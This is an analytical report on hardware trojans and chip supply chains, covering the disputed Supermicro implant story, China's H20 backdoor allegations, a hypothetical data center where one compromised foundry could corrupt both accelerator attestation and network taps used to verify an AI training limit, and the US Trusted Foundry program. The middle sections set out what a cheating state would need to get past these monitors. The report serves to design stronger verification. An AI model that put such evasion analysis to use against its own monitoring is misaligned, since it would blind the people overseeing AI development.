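In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security company Foxguard made a simpler implant with a $2 chip and about $190 worth of tools, according to Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware*. He soldered the chip inside a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and used it to take control of the firewall after it started up.

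Both researchers worked on equipment they had in front of them, so they did not have to get an extra part past a factory's inspections or keep it working unnoticed in thousands of servers. They also did not claim that such attacks are common. Boing Boing (2019) reports that both considered ordinary software attacks often just as effective, though not always as stealthy. Their work answers the objection that the implant was technically impossible, but not FitzPatrick's objection that a sensible attacker would choose something easier.

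### Whether this implant existed

Bloomberg's defense of its reporting deserves some weight. Bloomberg said it had spent more than a year on the 2018 story and conducted more than 100 interviews. It also published the companies' full denials. Fleishman noted that none of the parties had accused Bloomberg of inventing information. Reporters on intelligence matters often depend on anonymous sources, who could go to prison for speaking openly.

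Secrecy could also explain some of the denials. If the FBI was secretly monitoring Supermicro employees, it had good reason not to tell the company, so Supermicro's statement that nobody contacted it is compatible with a real investigation. Many officials at other agencies might not have known about the investigation either.

Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the statements from Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg reported that these companies had found the chips themselves, so some of their own staff should have known. Both companies investigated and flatly denied the report in statements under senior people's names, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. A company with something to hide would normally choose vaguer words. Gizmodo quoted an interview in which a senior engineer involved in Apple's investigation complained that nobody had given Apple a chip or a board to examine.

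The claim that Apple and Amazon found implants in their servers is therefore probably wrong. It is more plausible that US officials suspected tampering with Supermicro products and investigated it, because Bloomberg gathered more testimony for that, including from two named people who described FBI briefings. But the investigations don't prove that tampering occurred, and Bloomberg could not determine how they ended.

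A real incident involving altered firmware could also have become a story about a chip as people repeated it. "Code hidden in a chip" and "a hidden chip" sound similar, and investigators often describe such cases to people who are not hardware specialists. No direct evidence shows that this happened.

The allegation has weakened slightly with time. Krebs on Security (2018) noted the day after the first report that no other account corroborated it, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have publicly examined an altered board. News organisations still repeat the claim. The Israeli site ynet mentioned it in November 2026 as background to a story about Nvidia, without new evidence. The servers were probably scrapped years ago, so if anyone kept an altered board as evidence, it was most likely a government agency or one of its contractors.

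### An extra part on a board

The 2018 report describes attackers adding a separate chip to a circuit board. Even if every detail were true, it would not show a fab corrupting a customer's chip. Some fab must have made the added chip, but it would have made what its customer ordered. The processor, the BMC and the memory chip could all have matched their layouts.

A board implant and a trojan inside a chip differ in who can carry them out and how an inspector might find them. To add a board implant, an attacker needs influence over a board factory and knowledge of only a few of the board's connections. An inspector can look for the implant by comparing the board with its design, using X-rays if the part might lie between the layers. This inspection would miss a trojan inside one of the genuine chips, and microscopy of those chips would miss the implant.

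If one contractor assembled both the accelerator boards and the network taps used for an AI agreement, it could add implants to both, which would be another route to a shared failure. A shared fab would not by itself make this possible. Attestation would still offer some protection, because an implant elsewhere on the board can't simply read the attestation chip's private key, and altered firmware would normally change the measurement.

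### China's allegations about the H20

In 2025, Chinese authorities made a similar accusation about an American chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI accelerator, for sale in China under American export rules. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

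Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial that also covered kill switches and spyware. He argued that such features would help hackers.

China's allegation concerned features that the designer might have included deliberately, perhaps under pressure from its own government. In that case, the Taiwanese fab that made the H20 would only have followed Nvidia's layout. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion column, explains that companies have to build in remote disabling deliberately, usually through software, firmware or licensing controls. Sharma knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation, but he expected that future chips might contain kill switches.

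Later news has made the worry about future chips more reasonable. In December 2025, Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers see which countries their chips are running in. In November 2026, Democratic congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could build location tracking into its advanced AI chips. ynet, which reported his remarks, added that he was planning a bill to make chips check for a valid licence before they run. But even if Nvidia can add such features to new chips, that is not evidence that its older chips already had them.

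### What would settle the claims

One well-documented board could settle whether the Supermicro implant existed. Independent laboratories would need to show that the board had a part that was not in the approved design, and that the part interfered with the server. Serial numbers and custody records would have to link the board to a particular buyer, because someone could solder a spy chip onto an old motherboard today. Matching implants in several boards from one production batch, or a chip sealed between a board's layers, would suggest that the implant was added at the factory. Showing that the Chinese military ordered it would take further evidence, such as factory records or testimony.

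| Claim | Physical evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Extra chips on Supermicro boards | An altered board with a traceable history |
| Altered startup code in Defense Department computers, 2010 | Memory chips from the affected machines, with code that differs from the official firmware |
| Malware from an update site, 2014 | The downloaded file, with server records showing its source |
| A remote shutdown or tracking function in the H20 | An unmodified H20 that responds to a remote command or reports its location without its owner's consent |

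The H20 allegation concerns the designer, so an inspector would need the design files, the firmware and an explanation of every undocumented function. FitzPatrick pointed out in an interview with Fisher (*Q&A*) that such a function may exist only for debugging, so a demonstration would have to show what an outsider could do with it on a chip in normal use.

Disproving any of these claims is harder, because a sample of clean boards could miss a few altered ones, and a backdoor in the H20 could stay dormant during a test. Nvidia could reduce the doubt about the H20 by opening its design and firmware to Chinese inspectors, but that would reveal valuable secrets.

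## One compromised fab in a monitored AI data center

In this hypothetical example, a data center has 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 servers. The state that runs it, the prover, has agreed to limit AI training but secretly plans a training run that breaks the limit. Each accelerator signs statements about its firmware and software. A network tap on each server's link to the rest of the cluster hashes a random sample of the traffic. A rival state, the verifier, compares both sets of records with the work the prover has declared.

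The prover has to keep both sets of records looking innocent for a long time. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for AI work that uses thousands of accelerators for several months. Whether a trojan from one fab could hide such work depends on who made each chip, what influence the prover has over the manufacturer, and how many other steps have to succeed.

### Who makes each chip

Market research only partly shows which foundry makes which chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) ranks the ten largest foundries by revenue. A longer Chinese summary, 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), names some of the products behind each company's growth. The table applies this information to the invented data center, assuming it uses Nvidia accelerators. "Varies" means the answer depends on the exact part.

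| Chip | Designer | Foundry | Process | Packager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia | TSMC | 5/4 or 3 nm | TSMC or an assembly company |
| Memory base die | Samsung, for its own HBM4 memory | Samsung | Advanced | Varies |
| Attestation chip | Nvidia, as a block in the accelerator | TSMC | Same as accelerator | Same as accelerator |
| Server management controller | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
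| Network card | Varies | Varies; SMIC has orders for server networking chips | Varies | Varies |
| Programmable chip in the tap | Varies | Varies; UMC has orders for such chips for servers | Varies | Varies |

TrendForce links types of chip to foundries, so its figures don't show whether UMC made the chip in a particular tap or whether SMIC made any of the tap's parts. A verifier would have to get these details from each supplier, including which plant made each part, and then check them.

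Baker and colleagues note, citing a 2022 source, that Nvidia's accelerators have no block dedicated purely to security and instead use a broader "GPU System Processor". If attestation runs on a block inside the accelerator, the verifier can't buy that block from another foundry. A separate attestation chip would at least allow a choice of foundry.

The tap's main chip is probably programmable, meaning the buyer loads the circuit after manufacture. Fab staff would then not know which part of the silicon will hash the traffic. They could still alter the fixed parts, such as the circuitry that loads the buyer's design. Some tap designs, including the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), aim to limit the damage a bad chip can do.

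For the rest of the example, suppose that TSMC made the tap's programmable chip as well as the accelerator.

### How concentrated the foundries are

That assumption is realistic because TSMC dominates the foundry market. The table shows TrendForce's estimates of each foundry's share of revenue. The annual figures come from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and the latest quarter comes from ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

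| Foundry | Home | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* puts TSMC's share at a similar 73 percent. China's three largest foundries together had about 8.5 percent in the second quarter, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have added a lot of capacity for older processes, but most of the growth has been in advanced ones.

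These are shares of revenue, and an advanced wafer costs far more than one made on an older process, so TSMC's share of all the chips that foundries make is probably lower. The figures also exclude companies that make their own chips. Any of the five companies could make a simple monitoring chip on an older process, so the verifier can choose among foundries for the tap but has very little choice for a leading accelerator.

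Some researchers regard the concentration of chip manufacturing as an advantage. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls it a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, because new chips come from few places and inspectors would have fewer plants to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes the chip supply chain as narrow and suitable for monitoring.

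Inspections at the factory gate are mainly meant to find out where chips go. An inspector there can count the accelerators that leave, but the count doesn't show whether they match their layout. Chips are easier to track when few companies make them, but a hidden change at one company could then affect more of them. Inspectors inside the plants might help with both tracking chips and detecting changes, but they would need access to the masks and production records as well as the loading dock. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, and recommends the strictest checks for the chips whose corruption would do most harm.

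### Sharing a company, a plant or a mask

Two chips from the same foundry may have much less in common than the phrase "a shared fab" suggests.

| What the two chips share | What this gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Company | The same managers, computer systems and rules for staff |
| Plant | The same site, many of the same staff and the same local government |
| Process line | The same machines and recipes |
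| Mask set | One pattern, so that one edit reaches both chips |

Two chips made by the same company may come from different plants. TSMC, for example, has plants in Taiwan, China, Japan and the United States. A government can put pressure on a plant within its borders even if the company's headquarters are abroad. But someone at headquarters with access to many customers' layouts might affect chips made at different plants.

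The accelerator and the tap chip in the example probably don't share a process line either, because the accelerator needs one of TSMC's newest processes and the tap chip could use an older one. Even if both ran on one line, an attacker could not do much by tampering with the machines. A change to a machine's recipe affects every transistor of the same kind, so it would be more likely to ruin the chips than to make them report false data.

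The accelerator and the tap chip are made from different masks, so the prover would need a separate trojan fitted to each design. It would have to find the target circuit in both layouts and get both changes past the foundry's controls. A shared foundry means the prover has to penetrate one organisation instead of two, but it does little to reduce the technical work.

An edit to one chip's masks still reaches both the server and the tap if both contain that model of chip, whether it is a security chip, a memory chip or a management controller. Two different chips can also contain the same block of circuitry from an outside vendor. A trojan in that block would enter both designs before either reached a fab, so choosing different foundries would not help.

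The verifier can look for such overlaps by comparing the two parts lists, which is much cheaper than taking chips apart. It should compare model numbers, bought-in circuit blocks and plants, because comparing only foundry names could miss an overlap or flag one that doesn't matter.

### Three kinds of cheating state

The prover's influence over the foundry matters more than the foundry's market share. The table shows what three different provers could compromise through the fab.

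| The cheating state | Accelerator | Tap |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the fab that makes its accelerators | Yes, but the verifier distrusts them already | Only if a fab under its control also makes one of the tap's important chips |
| Has insiders at a foreign fab | Possibly | Possibly, if the same company makes its chips and the insiders can reach both products |
| Has neither | No | No |

A state that controls its own fab can alter its accelerators most easily, but it gains the least from doing so. The verifier knows who made the chips and, unless it has inspected them thoroughly, should give little weight to their attestations from the start. A trojan in the accelerator then only corrupts attestations that the verifier wasn't relying on. Verification depends on the origin of the tap, which still gives independent evidence if its chips come from a company and a plant beyond the prover's influence.

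A tap from a company in the verifier's own country could still contain networking or flash chips made by SMIC. The Chinese summary of TrendForce's figures attributes part of SMIC's growth to server networking chips and to rising demand for flash memory, which often stores a device's firmware. If the tap checks a signature on its firmware, a doctored flash chip can stop the tap from starting but can't easily make it run false code. The chip that samples and hashes the traffic matters more because no such check covers it.

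Now suppose the prover has no advanced fab and buys accelerators made by a foreign company. The verifier may have good reason to trust that company and might accept both its chips' attestations and a tap it makes. If the prover has recruited people inside the company, the shared source is much more dangerous than in the previous case, because both of the layers the verifier trusts may be compromised.

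A state with neither a fab nor insiders gains nothing from the shared foundry. It would have to exploit a firmware flaw, steal keys or tamper with the equipment after it leaves the fab. It might also get help from an ally that controls the fab, so the verifier has to consider both the prover's own industry and its alliances.

### What an insider would have to get past

The main public evidence on how hard it would be to alter a mask secretly is the single interview described earlier. The interviewee, who was from hardware manufacturing, told Baker and colleagues that many people would learn of the change, that software enforces the approvals, and that the company tests chips for physical anomalies.

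This account concerns changes to a chip already in production. An extra change to a new chip might attract less attention, because engineers make many legitimate corrections before the first masks are made. But the account suggests that a lone employee would struggle, and the insider in this example has to change two products.

Recent prosecutions in Taiwan provide some evidence about how well TSMC can control its staff. In April 2026, a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to 10 years in prison for obtaining trade secrets. He had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. According to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), the judge said Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance" by helping Tokyo Electron win business from TSMC. The court fined Tokyo Electron 150 million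 New Taiwan dollars, about $4.8 million, but found no evidence that the company had organised the theft.

From August 2023, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer wasn't authorized to use the relevant database, so he signed in with colleagues' passwords without their knowledge. He photographed files between May 2024 and June 2025 and sent the pictures to Chen, as 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports. Some of the material concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced.

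TSMC discovered the theft through an internal investigation and reported it to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*. By then the theft had been going on for almost two years. The engineer who used other people's passwords received a six-year sentence, and two others received sentences of three and two years. In July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

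A separate case has an alleged link to a rival state. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected espionage network with ties to the Chinese military. The indictment does not prove these allegations.

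Both cases concern theft, which leaves the files unchanged. A saboteur would have to alter a file, and the alteration would have to survive every later check and appear in the finished chip. Still, the cases show that employees of the leading foundry broke its rules on confidential files for many months, and that one of them got around an access control by borrowing passwords. Approvals that depend on the same kind of login would be weaker than they appear. TSMC also investigates its staff and reports them, which anyone recruited as a saboteur would have to consider.

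### Help from the designer

Inserting a trojan would be easier for a foundry insider with an accomplice who knows the design. In a NIST paper, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate how dangerous different combinations of accomplices would be. They consider three parties who could insert a trojan: the designer, the integrator (who combines the design with blocks from other vendors) and the manufacturer.

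They give a conspiracy of all three a severity of 10, which falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They therefore consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. A designer knows the chip well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, and inspectors can find such additions more easily.

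Rekhi and colleagues say that the scale shows which combination is worse but not by how much. The reasoning about manufacturers is also open to doubt. Changing the doping or swapping two cells adds no hardware, and the University of Michigan's analog trigger adds very little. Rekhi and colleagues also assume that more accomplices make the threat worse, because they can insert more trojans and one trojan may go unnoticed, but they don't count the greater risk that an accomplice reveals the plot.

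Their analysis covers the stages of making one chip, but the prover in this example has to corrupt two. Suppose the prover has one accomplice at the accelerator's designer and another at the foundry. The two can work together on the accelerator, but the foundry accomplice has to work alone on the tap unless the prover has also recruited someone at the tap's designer. Using different designers for the accelerator and the tap therefore provides some protection even when the same foundry makes both.

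If one company designed both chips, that company is also a shared point of failure. A prover with influence over it could corrupt both designs before they reached a fab, and buying the tap from a different foundry would not prevent this.

### What a joint deception needs

Getting two trojans through the fab is only part of the task. To hide the training run, all of these conditions have to hold:

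1. The attestation chip and the tap both contain a working trojan, and the altered units reach the right data center.
2. Both trojans take effect when the violation starts, and neither gives itself away before then.
3. The false records agree with each other and with everything else that the verifier can measure.
4. Both trojans survive inspection.
5. Everyone who knows about the scheme stays silent.

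No published experiment has shown conditions 2 and 3 for a pair of chips. The laboratory trojans in earlier sections each ran in one chip and did one fairly simple thing. A false attestation has to name approved software, and the tap's record has to match the traffic that software would have produced. The power meters should show a plausible amount of electricity. If the verifier reruns part of the declared work, the results have to roughly match. Any record that doesn't fit could start an investigation.

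A longer violation gives the verifier more chances to catch the prover. Suppose the training run takes 90 days, and each day's comparison has a 1 percent chance of revealing a contradiction. The prover then has a 40 percent chance of getting through all 90 days undetected (0.99^90). If the daily chance is 5 percent, that falls to about 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative and assume that each day's result is independent of the others. That assumption may not hold, because a perfectly consistent deception would pass every day and one with a systematic mistake might fail on the first.

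The verifier can take apart samples of both chips, and a trojan in either would make it suspect everything else from the same foundry. A small random sample could easily miss a few altered taps, but in this data center the prover would probably need to alter more than a few. Traffic from a training run that uses most of the 1,000 servers would pass through most of the 1,000 taps, so even a small sample would likely include an altered one.

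Whether the scheme stays secret depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it (an invented figure), the probability of it staying secret for five years would be about 60 percent with ten people and less than 1 percent with a hundred. Real conspirators don't act independently, and a state can vet them or tell each of them only part of the plan. Still, it matters a great deal whether the interviewee is right that many people would learn of a mask change.

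To make coordination harder, Baker and colleagues propose running the same computation on verifier-operated devices from different suppliers, which would reveal a backdoor that becomes active in only one. A verifier could likewise put two taps from different foundries on the same link and compare their hashes. The prover would then need insiders at a second company. The extra cost may be acceptable on a random selection of links, provided the prover can't tell in advance which ones have two taps.

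### The verifier's own computers

A shared fab could also affect the check meant to catch false records. The verifier may want to rerun declared work on the same model of accelerator the prover used, because other chips give slightly different results and run at different speeds. The accelerators in the verifier's trusted cluster would then come from the suspect foundry too.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could compromise such tests and suggest several remedies. The prover could convert its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts. If the results roughly match, any backdoor can have changed the chip's output only slightly. The verifier could also check whether the accelerator's speed and power use are plausible, using a model of the accelerator based on physical measurements. Or it could emulate the accelerator in software on other machines, but one interviewee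 put the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for very small samples.

Because the verifier possesses the trusted cluster, it can also use ordinary processors and network chips from a supplier it trusts, even if the accelerators are suspect, and the prover's staff can't reach the machines to activate a trojan by hand. However, the prover supplies the code and data for the rerun, and the data could contain a pattern that activates a trojan in the cluster's accelerators. Running at least some of the work on a different make of chip seems the most useful precaution, since it doesn't depend on finding the trojan.

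### How much a shared compromise changes

The invented figures from the first section can be applied to this data center. Attestation and the tap each miss 10 percent of violations, so they jointly miss 1 percent if their failures are independent. If c is the chance that a compromise has defeated both, the probability that both miss is

c + (1 − c) × 0.01.

With c at 5 percent, this is 5.95 percent. It makes a large difference whether the compromise is really shared, as the table shows.

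| Assumption | Chance that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| No compromise | 1.00% |
| 5% chance that attestation is useless, tap unaffected | 1.45% |
| Separate 5% chances for attestation and the tap | 2.10% |
| One 5% chance that both are useless | 5.95% |

In this example, moving the tap to a separate foundry would cut the risk from 5.95 to 2.10 percent, even if the new foundry is no more trustworthy than the old one, as long as the two fail for unrelated reasons. The benefit shrinks if the same state has insiders at both companies.

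If each layer missed 5 percent of violations instead of 10, the joint miss rate would fall only from 5.95 to 5.24 percent. Keeping each layer's miss rate at 10 percent but reducing the chance of a shared compromise from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the joint rate to 1.99 percent. At that 10 percent miss rate, shared compromise causes more joint misses than the layers' ordinary errors once its chance exceeds about 1 percent.

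If a prover makes its own accelerators and the verifier ignores their attestations, the verifier has only the tap, which misses 10 percent of violations when it works properly. A 5 percent chance that the tap is also compromised raises this to 14.5 percent. That is worse than any row of the table, mostly because the verifier has lost attestation. It would need another layer that doesn't depend on the prover's chips. Even a whistleblower program that misses half of all violations would cut the figure to 7.25 percent, if its failures are unrelated to the tap's.

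Nobody knows the value of c, the chance that the prover has corrupted both layers given that it is breaking the agreement. It should be higher than the chance for an average state, because a government that plans a secret training run has a strong motive to prepare for inspections. But a joint deception works only if all five conditions hold. A state that was certain to try would succeed about 3 percent of the time if each condition had an even chance of holding, and 33 percent of the time if each had an 80 percent chance. These figures assume that the conditions are unrelated, but a state that can keep its staff silent is probably better at meeting the others too. Modest changes in these guesses move c from a minor concern to the largest risk in the scheme, and the public evidence is too thin to show which guesses are right.

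## Trusted foundries

A state that distrusts foreign fabs can have its sensitive chips made at home by a company it has vetted. The United States has done this since 2004 through its Trusted Foundry program. A treaty partner could do the same for its monitoring devices, but the American experience shows that keeping a vetted fab up to date is hard, and that one state may not trust a fab that another has vetted.

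### One contract with IBM

In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the trusted foundry program the next year, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Chip manufacturing was moving to Asia, and officials worried that foreign suppliers would give adversaries more chances to insert malicious code or steal designs.

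The program relied entirely on IBM for its most advanced chips. IBM was then the only US-based company that could meet the government's needs. The first contract ran for ten years. A second followed in 2014 and could be extended to 2023 through one-year options, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies.

Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, told Congress on behalf of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that a leading-edge fab cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. The government's military orders are small and often have to continue for decades, so they have little influence on what manufacturers offer.

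From 2006, the program also accredited suppliers of older technology. By August 2014 it had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could make chips. Industry officials told the GAO that customers rarely used these suppliers, mainly because the suppliers lacked IBM's processes. Mak criticised the department for addressing malicious changes and leaks but not its dependence on one company, even though the Defense Science Board had urged the department in 2005 to plan ahead.

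In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its fabs to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. When the transfer closed in July 2015, the GAO saw no near-term alternative to these fabs. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from the defense industry association NDIA, explains that the Defense Department kept its access by persuading GlobalFoundries to run the former IBM operation through an American subsidiary.

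The program's technology still fell behind. In 2017, its finest process was 32 nanometres, while commercial foundries offered 14 and 16. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* describes how GlobalFoundries then gave up its 7-nanometre plans, closing the expected route to finer trusted chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) calls the program's sites "far behind the leading edge".

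The GAO's public testimony gives no total cost for the program. In 2023, GlobalFoundries won a third ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion (I-Connect007, *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). That averages $310 million a year, far too little to build and run a leading-edge fab for the government alone.

### What accreditation controls

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department agency, accredits suppliers for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing, among other services. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. In important military systems, chips designed or tailored for a military purpose must come from accredited suppliers.

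Accreditation mostly controls access. The strictest category, 1A, requires a facility cleared for secret work and staff with security clearances. Depending on the job, either secrecy rules or export controls limit who may see the design files. Suppliers must also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the chips at each stage. A vetted mask maker and an unbroken chain of custody make it harder to steal a layout, alter it and slip it back into production, one of the attacks NDIA describes.

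Accreditation does not show whether a finished chip matches its layout. NDIA lists comparing the two among the new methods that could extend trust to commercial fabs, so accreditation evidently did not require it. The usual electrical tests still apply, but they are weak at detecting dormant trojans.

The program's supporters in government accept this limit. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, presents the consensus of 27 experts whom she assembled as the Air Force's chief scientist. The panel considered it reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted a chip, but impossible to prove. It concluded that the trusted foundry mainly protects secrets. DMEA says that trusted sources will prevent tampering, but this is better read as a requirement on suppliers than as a test result.

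Most military chips don't go through the program because they are ordinary commercial products. GAO (2025) found that the department's efforts to trace its more than 200,000 suppliers had revealed little about the vast majority of them. A network tap built around an accredited chip would probably have the same gap, since its memory and power components would come from the open market.

### Checking data from commercial fabs

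The Defense Department has also been developing a method called quantifiable assurance. A commercial foundry makes the chip on its normal production line, and analysts search the line's records for signs of tampering. Modern fabs already keep these records to control quality.

In Coleman's examples, an unexpected delay might mean that someone had time to tamper with a batch, unusual process data might show that the foundry treated one batch differently, and other records could reveal that it made extra chips. The method also includes layout techniques that prevent or expose trojans.

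The congressional committee that ordered the review thought this approach was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. It would give the military access to high-volume commercial plants without requiring cleared staff or classified facilities. It also covers the design stage. The department was already trying it on a chip for GPS receivers.

The panel saw promise but found the method still at the prototype stage. It objected to the name, because nobody can quantify assurance. The method does little to keep designs secret, and it works only if foundries agree to share their data. The main pilot was part of a nearly $200 million investment, according to MeriTalk, but the panel considered the pilot under-resourced and without a clear roadmap. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the department to set supply-chain security standards by January 2021,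 as NDIA's *Trust and Assurance* notes, but in 2023 the panel still found significant gaps in standards.

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The department said it could not plan a switch until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one. The committee feared that this standard would be impossible to meet, since proving any security model is fundamentally difficult. The objection seems fair, because the trusted foundry has not met that standard either.

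If someone alters the layout before the masks are made, production data will not reveal it, because every batch follows the same altered pattern and none looks unusual. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the mask data with the customer's layout or take a finished chip apart.

The panel recommended using both approaches, which Breaking Defense (2023) summarises as one centred on people and one centred on data. Old plants without automation produce too little useful data, while extra staff controls at a highly automated plant would be costly and add little.

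The panel also judged mask making and wafer fabrication to be the least vulnerable stages for advanced chips. It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to make an undetected change there, and saw the highest risk in design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration. Sisejkovic and colleagues ranked foundries among the greatest threats, but they treated every foundry as untrusted, whereas the panel seems to have had in mind an adversary trying to get past a commercial company's controls. If the cheating state runs the fab, it also runs those controls, and the panel's reassurance no longer applies.

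### Capacity in 2026

The program has grown more in membership than in technology. According to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, it had 83 accredited firms in September 2024, up from 64 ten years earlier. Many of them don't make processors, or don't make chips at all.

| Company | What it offers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Chips down to 12 nm | Accredited plants in New York and Vermont |
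| SkyWater | Chip manufacturing in Minnesota, packaging in Florida | Both sites accredited |
| onsemi | Power components, made in New York | Accredited in October 2024 |
| Intel | 18A, a leading-edge process | Government funding, prototypes completed |

GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, which DMEA accredited in March 2023, appears to be the most advanced with a publicly reported accreditation. The panel found no plan at that time to accredit anything more advanced. The 12-nanometre process is of roughly the same generation as the one used to make Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017.

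Intel's Secure Enclave award is meant to close the gap. In September 2024, Intel announced that it would receive up to $3 billion to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the US government. The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* reports that the chips will use Intel's 18A process. The award pays for capacity but is not itself an accreditation.

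The plan to give Intel $3.5 billion to make military chips revived an old worry about relying on a single supplier. *Intel cleared to get $3.5 billion to make advanced chips for Pentagon*, by Shilov, describes the debate in Washington over this. The Defense Department withdrew the $2.5 billion it was supposed to contribute, which left the Commerce Department to pay. Shilov doubts that anyone could afford a separate cleanroom for military chips, and infers that Intel will meet the security requirements in some other way. If he is right, military and commercial wafers may share a building and many of the same machines.

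Progress was partial by late 2026. In July, Intel finished RAMP-C, an earlier program in which defense companies had prototypes made on 18A. ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* reports that Secure Enclave is to take the work to production volumes. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives a rough idea of the pace. Under an agreement with the government, Intel releases shares from escrow as it receives Secure Enclave payments. It released 13 million shares in the first half of 2026, and 143 million remained in escrow in June, so most of the money had probably not yet arrived.

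In November, Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. The United States may therefore eventually have a domestic source of leading-edge accelerators that its government trusts.

### Trusted by whom?

American accreditation of a fab gives China no reason to trust its chips. Employees with security clearances are trusted by the US government, which China would fear could ask them to insert a trojan. The strictest accreditation category also excludes most foreign fabs, and letting Chinese inspectors into an accredited plant would almost certainly defeat the purpose of accreditation. China would have a further objection to Intel, because the US government took a 10 percent stake in the company in August 2025.

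A rival might find production data slightly more persuasive, since one side could hand its records to the other. But the state that hosts the fab could falsify the records first.

The program's main strength is also of limited use to a treaty. A prover will want to know exactly what a monitoring device does before letting it into a data center, so the verifier would probably have to disclose the design. The verifier would then mainly need evidence that nobody altered the chip, and accreditation is weakest at providing that evidence.

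The model is more useful if each side makes only the monitors that it places in the other side's data centers. American taps would monitor Chinese clusters, and vice versa. A prover could then no longer corrupt both the accelerator and the tap through one fab, unless it had insiders in the verifier's industry.

In one case from the earlier example, the prover makes its own accelerators, so the verifier can rely only on the tap. A 5 percent chance that the tap was compromised gave a 14.5 percent chance of missing a violation. If domestic production cut the chance of compromise to 1 percent, the chance of a miss would fall to 10.9 percent. Almost all of that remaining chance comes from the tap's ordinary errors, which a better fab can't fix.

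National production does not reduce the prover's fear of espionage and sabotage. A passive optical splitter, which diverts some of the light from a fibre, would let the tap receive traffic without sending anything back into the link. The prover could also control the tap's outgoing data and take apart random samples of the devices. Each measure gives the prover more contact with the device and therefore more opportunities to interfere with it.

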